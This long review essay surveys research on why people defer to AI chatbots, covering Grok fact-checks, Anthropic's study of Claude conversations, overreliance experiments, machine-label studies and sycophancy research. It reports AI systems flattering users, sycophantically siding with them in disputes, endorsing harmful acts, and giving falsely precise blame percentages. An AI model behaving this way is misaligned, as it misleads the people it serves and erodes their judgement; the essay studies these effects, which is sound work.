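On the social network X, users can tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, under a post and ask whether the post is true. In *@Grok is this true?* (2025), Renault, Mosleh and Rand examined more than 1.6 million such requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, from February to September 2025. Many of the requests concerned politics and current events. Fact-checking requests made up less than a tenth of users' direct interactions with the two bots. When both bots checked the same post, they gave the same verdict only about half the time.

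Grok alone could give users conflicting answers. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, studied Grok's replies about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport. Some replies said the airport had not been destroyed and others said strikes had damaged it, occasionally within the same minute, so a user who read only one reply would not have seen the contradiction.

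The requests are weak evidence that people treat Grok as a neutral referee, because they are public and the person asking often has an audience in mind. A user who has already decided that a post is false may tag Grok to embarrass the poster. Others may tag it because that is quicker than opening a search engine. Renault and colleagues also found in an experiment that Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, which suggests that not everyone sees Grok as impartial.

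### Handing over judgement to Claude

Chat records show how people talk to AI in private, when they have no audience to impress. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the researchers did not read individual chats. One Claude model screened out irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on scales from "none" to "severe". Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group.

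They looked for three ways in which a conversation could undermine someone's autonomy: by distorting their beliefs, by taking over their moral judgements, or by taking over decisions and actions that depend on their values. They also rated "authority projection", which means treating Claude as an authority whose guidance is superior or definitive. A mild example is "you're the expert on this", a moderate one is "you know better than me", and a severe one is "I submit to your wisdom completely". These are the approximate rates that Anthropic gives in its summary of the study:

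| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to take over moral judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to take over decisions and actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

These rates are averages over all subjects, including software development, which made up about 40% of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software. People therefore seem to hand over their judgement most often on questions that have no established correct answer.

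Users who handed over moral judgements asked questions such as "am I wrong" and "who is right", and rarely argued with the reply. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", and in some disputes it divided the blame by percentage. Claude had no way to measure blame, but a percentage looks like the result of a calculation, much like the cost-benefit ratios used by the engineers Porter studied. Sharma and colleagues found that such false precision was the second most common way Claude could distort beliefs, after sycophantic agreement.

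But in the severe cases, some users called Claude "Master", "Daddy" or "goddess" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Claude's most common role in the moderate and severe cases was expert, mentor or adviser. These are all roles for a person or a god, which doesn't suggest that the users saw Claude as an impartial instrument. The study had no category for believing that Claude is unbiased, so it doesn't show how many of the people who asked "who is right" thought they were consulting a neutral party.

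The figures for authority projection may also be less exact than they look. Severe cases outnumber moderate ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. The classifier sometimes got the relationship backwards, flagging users who made Claude call *them* "Master". Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that counts "mild" as a match for "none". If it wrongly labelled 0.5% of ordinary conversations as mild authority projection, those errors would account for 1 in 200 conversations, most of the 1 in 175 it found. The initial screening also missed about a tenth of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem, which would tend to lower the figures.

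Deferring to Claude can be reasonable, and Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm in far fewer conversations. About 0.018% contained evidence that someone had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Such evidence was more common where users treated Claude as an authority. This figure is probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may not return to tell Claude.

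Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of regretting what they had done, but users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still tended to approve. The rate of potentially harmful conversations in this sample rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They can't say why, since the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

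### Who gets to study the chats

AI companies hold most of the chat records and choose which analyses to publish. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Reuel co-leads a project that collects conversations with users' consent, but people who agree to share their chats may not be typical users.

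In August 2026, Anthropic published results from a pilot in which outside researchers chose the questions. A Stanford group studied about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May. In over half, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters of conversations the user set the direction, and users usually adapted Claude's output instead of copying it. This suggests that people often give a model important tasks but much less often give up control of them.

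The outside researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for each chat, and they received the totals. The wording of a question affects Claude's answers much as it affects those of survey respondents. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a question about each user's attitude to running. Claude might conclude that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is a stationary activity. If a question asks for a problem in every chat, Claude will find one. The appendix recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". The study of authority projection had a "none" level, which avoids the most serious form of this problem, though its written summaries may still exaggerate.

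Chat records also miss what people do outside the chat. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations for signs of careful use. When Claude produced something like a document or an app, users gave more detailed instructions, but the share of conversations in which they checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower, and the share in which they questioned Claude's reasoning was 3.1 points lower. They may have trusted the result because it looked finished. They may also have checked it outside the chat, for example by testing the app or showing the document to a colleague.

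### Watching people accept false answers

In a laboratory study, researchers can record more of what people do, and can plant errors so that they know when someone has accepted one. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people from two universities do three tasks with a chatbot based on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers instructed the chatbot to give a wrong ranking, 11 altered facts about the article and 20 false travel details, such as incorrect admission prices. The chatbot defended these errors if anyone challenged them.

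For the summary and the trip, the overreliance score was the share of the planted errors that reached the participant's final answer. Someone who left 4 of the 11 errors in their summary would score about 36%. For the ranking, the researchers compared how far each person's answers were from NASA's with and without the chatbot. Liu and colleagues measured trust in the model separately from reliance, using a questionnaire.

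A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers then used software to find sequences of actions that went with high or low scores:

- On the trip, people who relied heavily on the chatbot copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. More careful users did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text.
- On the summary and the trip, some careful users began by scrolling through the task page, apparently to read it before using the chatbot's answer.
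- On the ranking, heavy users went back to the chatbot's answer for each item, while careful users read it and then ranked the items themselves.
- A few people paused for a long time before asking the chatbot about the ranking, and then adopted its answer anyway.

One participant asked the chatbot what conditions on the moon were like and how each item might help, then used the answers to rank the items themselves. They relied on the chatbot for facts but made the judgement on their own. Another asked for the finished list and copied its order. A count of messages would miss this difference in how people relied on the chatbot.

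These patterns are associations, and only 18 of the 154 clusters of behaviour that the software originally found had clearly high or low overreliance. The pattern of hesitating and then giving in comes from just nine people. Liu and colleagues interpret rapid copying as quick, intuitive thinking, which is plausible, but the experiment gave people other reasons to copy. Each task had a 15-minute limit, and the researchers made the tasks hard enough that participants would need the chatbot's help. They also told participants to use it and to take the work seriously, or their pay might be reduced. Someone who pastes a false museum price because they think software has no reason to lie about a museum leaves the same log as someone who pastes it just to finish in time.

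## Experiments on machine labels and machine-like manner

Experimenters can separate trust in machines from haste by giving everyone the same advice and randomly telling some people that a machine produced it. If people defer to machines because they are machines, people who see that label should move further towards the advice. They did in some well-known experiments from 2019, but in most recent ones the label made no difference or slightly lowered trust.

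### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People often prefer a human forecaster to a statistical formula that predicts better. To find out why, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to act as university admissions officers and predict how past business students had ranked among their classmates. Some people first made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answers, some watched a statistical model make 15, some did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. The bonus paid $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

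Participants would have earned $1.78 on average using the model's forecasts and $1.38 using their own. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Their confidence in it averaged 2.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts. Seeing their own errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. The pattern held in later studies where the model made about half as much error as the participants, and in one where the alternative was a stranger's forecasts. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human perform. The 610 who saw the model do better were still, as a group, among the least likely to choose it.

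Perhaps people lose more confidence in a machine than in a human after a single error because they expect the machine to be right every time and already know that humans make mistakes. Whatever the reason, this loss of confidence depends on seeing the errors. A couple who ask a chatbot which of them should apologise have no correct answer to check its reply against, so they may never have a reason to lose confidence in it.

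In the 2015 paper, participants who had not seen the model make errors chose it more often than the human. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) pointed out that the paper therefore does not show that people dislike algorithms in general, although other researchers had begun to cite it as proof that they do. Logg, Minson and Moore then tested the effect of the label alone. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. The true weight was 164 pounds, and the advice was the average guess of 415 earlier participants. Half the participants read that description of the advice, and the other half read that an algorithm had calculated it from earlier participants' estimates.

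The average weight of advice, meaning the fraction of the distance from their first guess to the advice that people moved, was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human label. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 with the algorithm label and 149 with the human one. People's confidence that they were within ten pounds also rose about twice as much after the algorithm's advice. Logg and colleagues found similar gaps when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 and 0.21) and how much a stranger would enjoy a date with someone (0.38 and 0.26). The 119 researchers they asked to predict the result of the dating experiment expected, on average, that people would give the human advice more weight.

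These results are the strongest evidence for the idea that a machine label by itself increases deference. But the effect shrank when people had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement, and professionals who made forecasts regularly gave the algorithm less weight than other people did, which made their forecasts somewhat less accurate. Participants also understood "algorithm" to mean something quite mechanical. When Logg and colleagues asked people to define it, 42% described mathematics, an equation or a calculation. Those definitions fit a program that averages guesses much better than they fit a chatbot.

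### Tasks that seem objective

Whether people prefer human or algorithmic advice also depends on the question. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. One measured how often people clicked on adverts for advice. For financial advice, 1.8% clicked when the adviser was human and 1.6% when it was an algorithm. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%.

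Castelo and colleagues explain this by how objective the task seems, meaning how far it involves measurable facts. "Objective" here describes the task, not the adviser. They changed how objective the same task seemed by telling some participants that stock prices depend on numerical indicators and others that feelings and intuition drive them. Among participants who had read nothing suggesting that algorithms have human abilities, reliance on an algorithm's stock forecast was 0.41 with the numerical description and 0.22 with the emotional one.

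People also became more willing to let an algorithm match romantic partners when Castelo and colleagues told them that numerical analysis helps with it. Claude sometimes divided the blame for a quarrel by percentage, which might have a similar effect, but these experiments didn't test that.

The gap also closed among participants who read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions. Their two stock-forecast scores were 0.36 and 0.40. So people relied more on a machine for an intuitive task when it seemed less like a machine.

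Reviews of the field find a mild preference for humans over AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and reports an average Cohen's d of −0.21. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of −0.21 means that about 58% of people who judged a human would give a rating above the average for AI. According to the review, this resistance to AI varies with context, is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it.

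A separate review in *Psychological Bulletin*, summarised by MIT Sloan, covers more than 160 studies and 80,000 people. People preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than humans at the task and when the task did not require personal treatment. Forecasting a product's sales meets both conditions, but deciding whether to move one's father into a care home fails at least one. This makes it more surprising that people bring such questions to chatbots.

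### Labels on written messages

People can easily move their own answer towards a number they are given, but most of what a chatbot produces is prose, which can persuade by its arguments regardless of who wrote it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a message supporting each of four policies that few people hold strong views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They showed one message to each of 1,601 Americans. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

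The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Readers who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. This is a null result, but the interval is narrow enough that any advantage of the AI label over the human expert label was probably under a point, or less than a tenth of the messages' effect. Nearly everyone noticed and believed the label, so inattention does not explain the result. Older readers responded less to the AI label than to the human one.

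Gallegos and colleagues called both sources experts, which may be part of the explanation. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the same AI-written advice higher when it was labeled as an expert's than when it had no label (d = 0.47 for both overall quality and how well it suited the situation). People may care much more about a source's expertise than about whether it is a machine. If so, labeling an AI an expert could help even if no one believes that machines are impartial.

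A machine byline also has little effect on how readers judge news. Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, suspected that earlier studies had conflicted because readers missed the author's name or because the stories were too dull for bias to matter. He told some of his 820 participants to look at the author, and compared data-driven stories with divisive ones. The byline made no significant difference to nine of eleven outcomes, but readers found stories attributed to a human more authentic and more trustworthy.

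Even those two differences are weak evidence. If the outcomes were independent and the byline did nothing, two or more of eleven tests would pass the usual 5% threshold about 10% of the time. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, also found no general preference for human answers to economic questions. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that AI labels made people think content was less accurate but had limited effects beyond that.

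The Debrief reports on a study in which disclosing that AI had written a text made correct information seem less credible and misinformation more credible. In a sample with equal amounts of each, these effects could cancel out, and the researchers would report that the label did nothing even though it led readers to make both errors more often. Most label experiments use only one kind of message, so they can't detect these opposite effects.

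### Persuasion by facts

In earlier experiments, conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by unusually large amounts (d = 0.79 and 1.15). Participants had been told they would talk to a neutral AI, so they might have deferred to it because it seemed to be an impartial machine. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested this with 2,193 Americans by removing one feature of the conversation at a time.

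One group learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and the conversation worked about as well on them. The effect also persisted when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the AI's replies, or replaced the dialogue with a single message. Only telling the AI to persuade people without facts or arguments substantially reduced the effect. Participants' own explanations also suggested that the facts and arguments mattered.

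On the definitions used here, this is mostly persuasion and not deference, since people changed their minds because of what the AI told them. But the planned sample was only large enough to detect a halving of the effect, so apparent neutrality could still account for a smaller part of it. Participants also all knew they were talking to an AI. A person can believe that a machine is arguing for one side and still assume that it gets its facts right, so disclosing its purpose doesn't remove every kind of perceived objectivity.

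### Randomised labels and measured beliefs

Some studies find that perceived objectivity increases trust, but they often measure people's belief that machines are objective instead of changing it. When an experimenter assigns labels at random, the groups are alike on average in everything else, so a difference in trust must come from the label or from chance. When the belief is only measured, people who hold it may also be more trusting in general or know less about computers, and either could explain why they trust a chatbot.

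In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) had 233 people read a short factual claim from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. The stated source made no significant difference overall, but people who held the positive machine heuristic more strongly rated the claim as more credible and less biased. The sample for this result included people who read the human journalist's claim, and a belief about machines should not improve their view of it. General trustfulness, or a habit of giving high ratings, would produce the same pattern.

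It is more convincing if the belief changes how people respond to a random label. Wischnewski and Krämer (2022), in *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption*, gave participants a human-written article for or against gender-neutral language in German, and told them that either a journalist or an algorithm had written it. They recruited 477 people and left out those with no opinion on the issue. Participants rated the article's trustworthiness and their belief that machines do objective, unbiased and accurate work, both from 1 to 7. One of the statistical models gives

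trust in the human's article − trust in the algorithm's article = 0.95 − 0.22 × belief in machine objectivity

For someone whose belief is 2, the human's article scores about 0.5 points higher. At 6, the algorithm's scores about 0.4 points higher. The two are equal at 4.3, close to the average participant's 3.8, so the label had almost no effect on average, even though it had opposite effects on people with weak and strong beliefs. Jung and colleagues also found a difference between the human and the bot only among people with a strong belief in the machine heuristic, although they hadn't planned that analysis.

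Wischnewski and Krämer hoped that people would be fairer to opposing views if the author seemed impartial. Participants judged the algorithm's article in a less partisan way, but only because they trusted it less when they agreed with it. They were no more open to opposing arguments from a machine than from a journalist. The researchers asked about belief in machines after participants read the article, so reading it could have influenced their answers.

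### Two beliefs that cancel out

In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether the positive and negative machine heuristics offset each other. They showed 291 American adults headlines in simulated social media posts and told them that either an AI system or human fact-checkers had marked some of the headlines as false. Participants also saw evidence that contradicted the post, a warning about suspicious wording, or no explanation.

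People trusted the AI and the humans about equally. Those who thought the system was more objective and precise than a person trusted it more, and those who thought it lacked human judgement trusted it less. Suppose that an AI label raises both beliefs by one point, and that each point of the positive belief adds 0.3 to trust while each point of the negative belief subtracts 0.3. The two effects cancel, so the label doesn't change trust overall. In an experiment where the task requires more judgement, the negative belief might subtract 0.5 instead. The label would then lower trust by 0.2, and the researchers would report that people distrust machines.

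In *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, Liao told Penn State that studies which only compare AI with humans "get a lot of inconsistent results" for this reason. This is a good explanation, though it rests partly on measured beliefs, which have the weakness described above. Participants understood explanations that cited contradicting evidence better than ones that warned about wording, but citing evidence also made them more likely to think that a machine lacks the necessary judgement. They thought AI was good at spotting telltale phrases and humans were better at piecing together evidence from several sources.

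The scientists who championed the camera valued its lack of judgement, but many people now see the same lack in a machine as a fault, at least when they want somebody to weigh evidence.

### When a machine disagrees with a doctor

A machine's opinion can also change how people see a human expert. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cheng Chen and colleagues gave 135 American adults a short online therapy session about everyday stress. In the session, "Dr. Alex" recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

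When CareBot agreed with the doctor, participants found the doctor's assessment more credible. When it disagreed, they felt more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. The increase in uncertainty was especially large among people who believed that machines are more accurate, objective and precise than humans. This is some of the more direct evidence that perceived objectivity gives a machine authority.

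But Dr. Alex was also a chatbot, because a team of real doctors could hardly have given every participant a consistent experience. Over half of the participants thought Dr. Alex seemed human-like, and CareBot's opinion had these effects only on them. The experiment also varied whether CareBot agreed but not whether the second opinion came from a machine, so a disagreement between two human doctors might worry patients just as much. Participants reported their impressions and did not have to choose a treatment, so the experiment doesn't show whose advice they would have followed.

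### Better ratings, same donations

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, measured both opinions and behaviour. They entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize each would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some discussed it in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest had no adviser. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers. The averages were:

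| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality of the adviser (1 to 7) | 5.82 | 4.45 | |
| Trustworthiness of the adviser (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | |
| How convincing the advice was | 5.01 | 3.45 | |
| How much it changed their mind | 2.92 | 2.43 | |
| Donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

The differences in the ratings were large (d = 0.98 for rationality and 0.92 for trustworthiness). The rationality questions included whether people expected the adviser to "objectively consider all of the facts", so they come close to measuring perceived objectivity. But donations did not differ significantly. The reported test is consistent with the AI group giving anywhere from about £8 less to £3 more than the group with human advisers.

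The AI and human advisers wrote very different content, so the ratings don't show that people prefer a machine's advice when the content is the same. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation and the humans 65. The AI also shared more facts about the charity and was much more likely to give reasons. A person who made as much effort might have earned similar ratings. Only 64% of those with a human adviser believed they were talking to a person, even though the researchers had promised not to deceive anyone. The main results were the same among those who did believe this.

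The equal donations don't show that people ignored the AI, either. If a woman plans to give £20 and the adviser endorses that amount, she will give £20 whether she defers completely or ignores the advice. This probably happened often, as the AI affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When advisers named a sum, it averaged about £36 for both the AI and the humans. Yet when Maier and colleagues asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the entire £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. The model apparently adapted its advice to the person it was talking to, so deferring to it would have changed donations little.

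### A chatty manner and a verification button

In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar found that a chatbot was more persuasive when its manner was friendly than when it was cold and mechanical. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people trusted chatbots because they seem like impersonal instruments. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose one question from a set of samples, and the assistant answered with false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

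The researchers randomly varied two things. The assistant's style was either more or less conversational, and participants had one of four versions of a verification tool:

- no tool
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that they had to click to check the answer before going on
- a button that they could click if they wanted to

Participants who talked to the more conversational assistant found its false claims more credible. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the negative heuristic, the idea that a machine is mechanical and incapable of judgement. They say chatty replies made people less likely to think of the assistant this way, which removed a reason to doubt it. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), Sundar says such replies also seem tailored because they address the user's particular question.

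This fits the result from Castelo and colleagues, whose participants relied more on an algorithm for an intuitive task after reading about its human-like abilities, and is good evidence against the idea that a machine-like *manner* persuades people. Perceived objectivity could still matter, because every participant knew that the assistant was an AI. Someone can assume that a program has no reason to lie and also feel that it understands them, and neither belief gives them a reason to check what it says. The random assignment shows that the style changed trust, but the explanation for that change depends on beliefs that the researchers only measured.

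The verification tool was meant to counter the positive heuristic, but it worked only for participants who clicked a button. The warning icon alone did not reduce trust in the system. When the check was optional, nearly half of the participants used it, and those who did were less likely to accept the false claims.

People who choose to click may have been suspicious already, so comparing them with people who don't click could exaggerate the benefit. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone given it had to click, so that whole group can be compared fairly with the group that had no tool. The groups were also fairly small. If they were equal in size, about 119 people had the optional button, and about 60 of them used it, split between the two styles of assistant.

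A bigger limitation is that all the assistant's answers were wrong, so the experiment could measure overreliance but not underreliance. Measuring underreliance would require giving some participants correct health advice and seeing whether they still accept it after checking. Real users would also need a reliable source to check against, and an optional button doesn't help the half who don't press it.

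### Why the results differ

The findings differ partly because the studies compare the machine with different alternatives. Logg and colleagues found that participants favoured an algorithm's advice over that of other ordinary people, but that this preference was weaker when the alternative was their own judgement. Gallegos and colleagues found no advantage for the machine over a human expert. These results could all be true of the same person, who might trust a calculator over a stranger's guess but not over an economist. A chatbot's influence at home therefore depends partly on who else the user could consult, such as a doctor who is not available for three weeks or a friend who always takes the user's side.

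Results also depend on what is measured. Asking people how much they trust a source prompts them to think about its reputation, and many have heard that AI makes things up. How much they change an answer after receiving advice depends more on the advice. This may be why AI labels can lower accuracy ratings while barely affecting persuasion. Maier and colleagues found much higher ratings for the AI but no clear change in behaviour, so a questionnaire can either understate or overstate the AI's influence on behaviour.

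The machines have also changed. Participants in 2015 judged a statistical formula, and those in 2019 an unnamed algorithm, while participants in 2026 had probably used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes. The experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that seeing a machine make mistakes lowers people's confidence in it, but only when they can recognise the mistakes. A preference found in 2019 is therefore weak evidence about how people treat a chatbot now.

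Most of these experiments gave one person advice about one decision. In a quarrel, two people want different things, which seems to change what they look for in an adviser. *Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making* (Ulqinaku, Cakanlar and Sarial Abi, 2025) reports five studies in which people were less averse to an algorithm when deciding together than when deciding alone. It attributes the difference to a stronger wish for neutrality. People were also more likely to use an algorithm when the partners had different goals. This is the closest experimental match to the couples who ask ChatGPT to settle their arguments. But the studies concern which recommender people choose, and a partner who agrees to consult a neutral machine may still reject its verdict.

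## Experiments on sycophancy and perceived neutrality

Labeling a message as coming from a machine seems, by itself, to add little to its influence. But when people ask a chatbot to judge a quarrel they are in, the reply tends to favor them, and those who think the chatbot is neutral may count its agreement as independent support.

### What an agreement is worth

Suppose a colleague confirms a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. Her agreement is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds by 4.5. Someone who starts out 50% confident in the claim, which is odds of 1 to 1, should move to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%.

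If a chatbot agrees with the user 90% of the time whether the claim is true or false, the multiplier is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and the user's belief should stay at 50%. A user who gives the chatbot's agreement the same weight as the colleague's will move to 82%. After three agreements that the user treats as independent, the odds reach 4.5³, or about 91 to 1, and the user is 99% sure even though none of the agreements was evidence for the claim.

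Most chatbots probably fall between these two cases. If a chatbot confirms 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, its agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises belief from 50% to 60%. Its disagreement is more informative, because it rejects only 10% of true claims but 40% of false ones. An objection therefore divides the odds by 4 and lowers belief from 50% to 20%. A user who knows how sycophantic a chatbot is can still learn from it by discounting its agreement and taking its objections seriously. But someone who thinks a machine has no reason to take sides may well misjudge how sycophantic it is, and so misread its answers.

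### A guessing game with numbers

A chatbot can also mislead by its choice of examples. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a person who sees some evidence, forms a hypothesis and tells a chatbot about it. An unbiased chatbot replies with examples drawn from the world as it is. A sycophantic one replies with examples that would be typical if the person's hypothesis were true. The person then updates by Bayes' rule,

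p(hypothesis | example) ∝ p(example | hypothesis) × p(hypothesis)

and assumes that the examples are a fair sample.

An experiment tested the model with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Players see the sequence 2-4-6 and try to work out its rule. Here the rule was that all three numbers must be even, but a natural first guess is that they must also rise by two.

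Suppose the game uses only the even numbers from 2 to 20. Then 1,000 sequences satisfy the true rule, and only eight of them rise by two at each step. If the chatbot shows 8-10-12, a player who thinks it picked at random will reason that the chance of seeing this sequence is 1 in 8 under their guess and 1 in 1,000 under the true rule, so the odds in favour of the guess rise by a factor of 125. This reasoning would be sound if the example were random, but a sycophantic chatbot picked it because it fits the guess. A random sequence, such as 14-2-8, would almost certainly have refuted the guess.

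In the model, each person grows more confident in their first guess, but beliefs across many people do not move towards the truth. If 60% of people start out believing that the numbers rise by two and 40% that they only need to be even, the split will on average be the same after the conversation. This happens even without wishful thinking, as long as people believe that the chatbot is showing them a fair sample.

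Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people to play three rounds with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In each round, players stated their guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences:

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Players who found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
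| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked (no instruction) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Players who used the ordinary chatbot became more confident, although 94% of them had the wrong rule. Those who saw random sequences became much less confident, which was appropriate because most of them were wrong too. The chatbot that fitted sequences to the player's guess could use only sequences that also obeyed the true rule, so a chatbot can mislead people with only genuine examples. With a fifth version, instructed to make players feel intelligent and correct, 11.8% of players found the rule, slightly more than with the ordinary chatbot.

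The difference in discovery between players who saw sequences that fitted their guess and players who saw sequences that contradicted it could easily be due to chance. About 16% of the players who saw random sequences didn't give a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, and the missing players may have been the most confused. The ordinary chatbot may also have been following instructions, since a request for help with a guess can be read as a request to support it. The researchers didn't ask whether players thought the chatbot was neutral, and a human host who picked the same sequences might have misled them just as much.

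### Advice about who was in the wrong

Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, began studying relationship advice after learning that undergraduates were using AI to draft breakup texts, according to Stanford University (2026). The resulting paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, appeared in *Science* in March 2026. It reports tests of 11 models and three experiments with 2,405 people.

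The models judged 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had decided that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree because a park had no bins, and GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable". When people described harmful or dishonest actions, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to a document, the models endorsed the action in 47% of the replies that took a side.

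The 51% partly reflects how the researchers chose the posts. Reddit had blamed every poster in the sample, so any disagreement with Reddit counted as sycophancy, even if the model was just a poor judge. A better test is to describe the same conflict from each side. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) did this with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 1,591 pairs of stories. In 25% of the pairs, the model told both sides that they were not at fault. Some conflicts have no guilty party, so not all of these verdicts were sycophantic, but a model given only one account at a time can easily side with both people.

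Cheng's team then studied how such verdicts affect people. In the first experiment, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. Some replies sounded like a close friend and others like a machine. The second experiment used only the machine-like replies and told some participants that an AI had written them and others that a person had. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unacceptable.

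The table shows how much higher or lower the sycophantic group's average was, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, AI or human label | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Yet people thought the sycophantic replies were better and trusted their source more. In the live chat, participants who received sycophantic replies rated their likelihood of returning to the chatbot for similar questions 13% higher.

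These figures compare approval with condemnation, so they don't show how either would compare with no advice. Approval may have made people feel more justified, condemnation may have made them feel less justified, or both. The researchers left out a neutral reply because people often took neutral replies as approval. They also chose real conflicts in which either side might have had a case, so participants who felt more justified were not necessarily mistaken. But the sycophantic chatbot was realistic, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed people's behaviour about as often when given the same conversations without special instructions.

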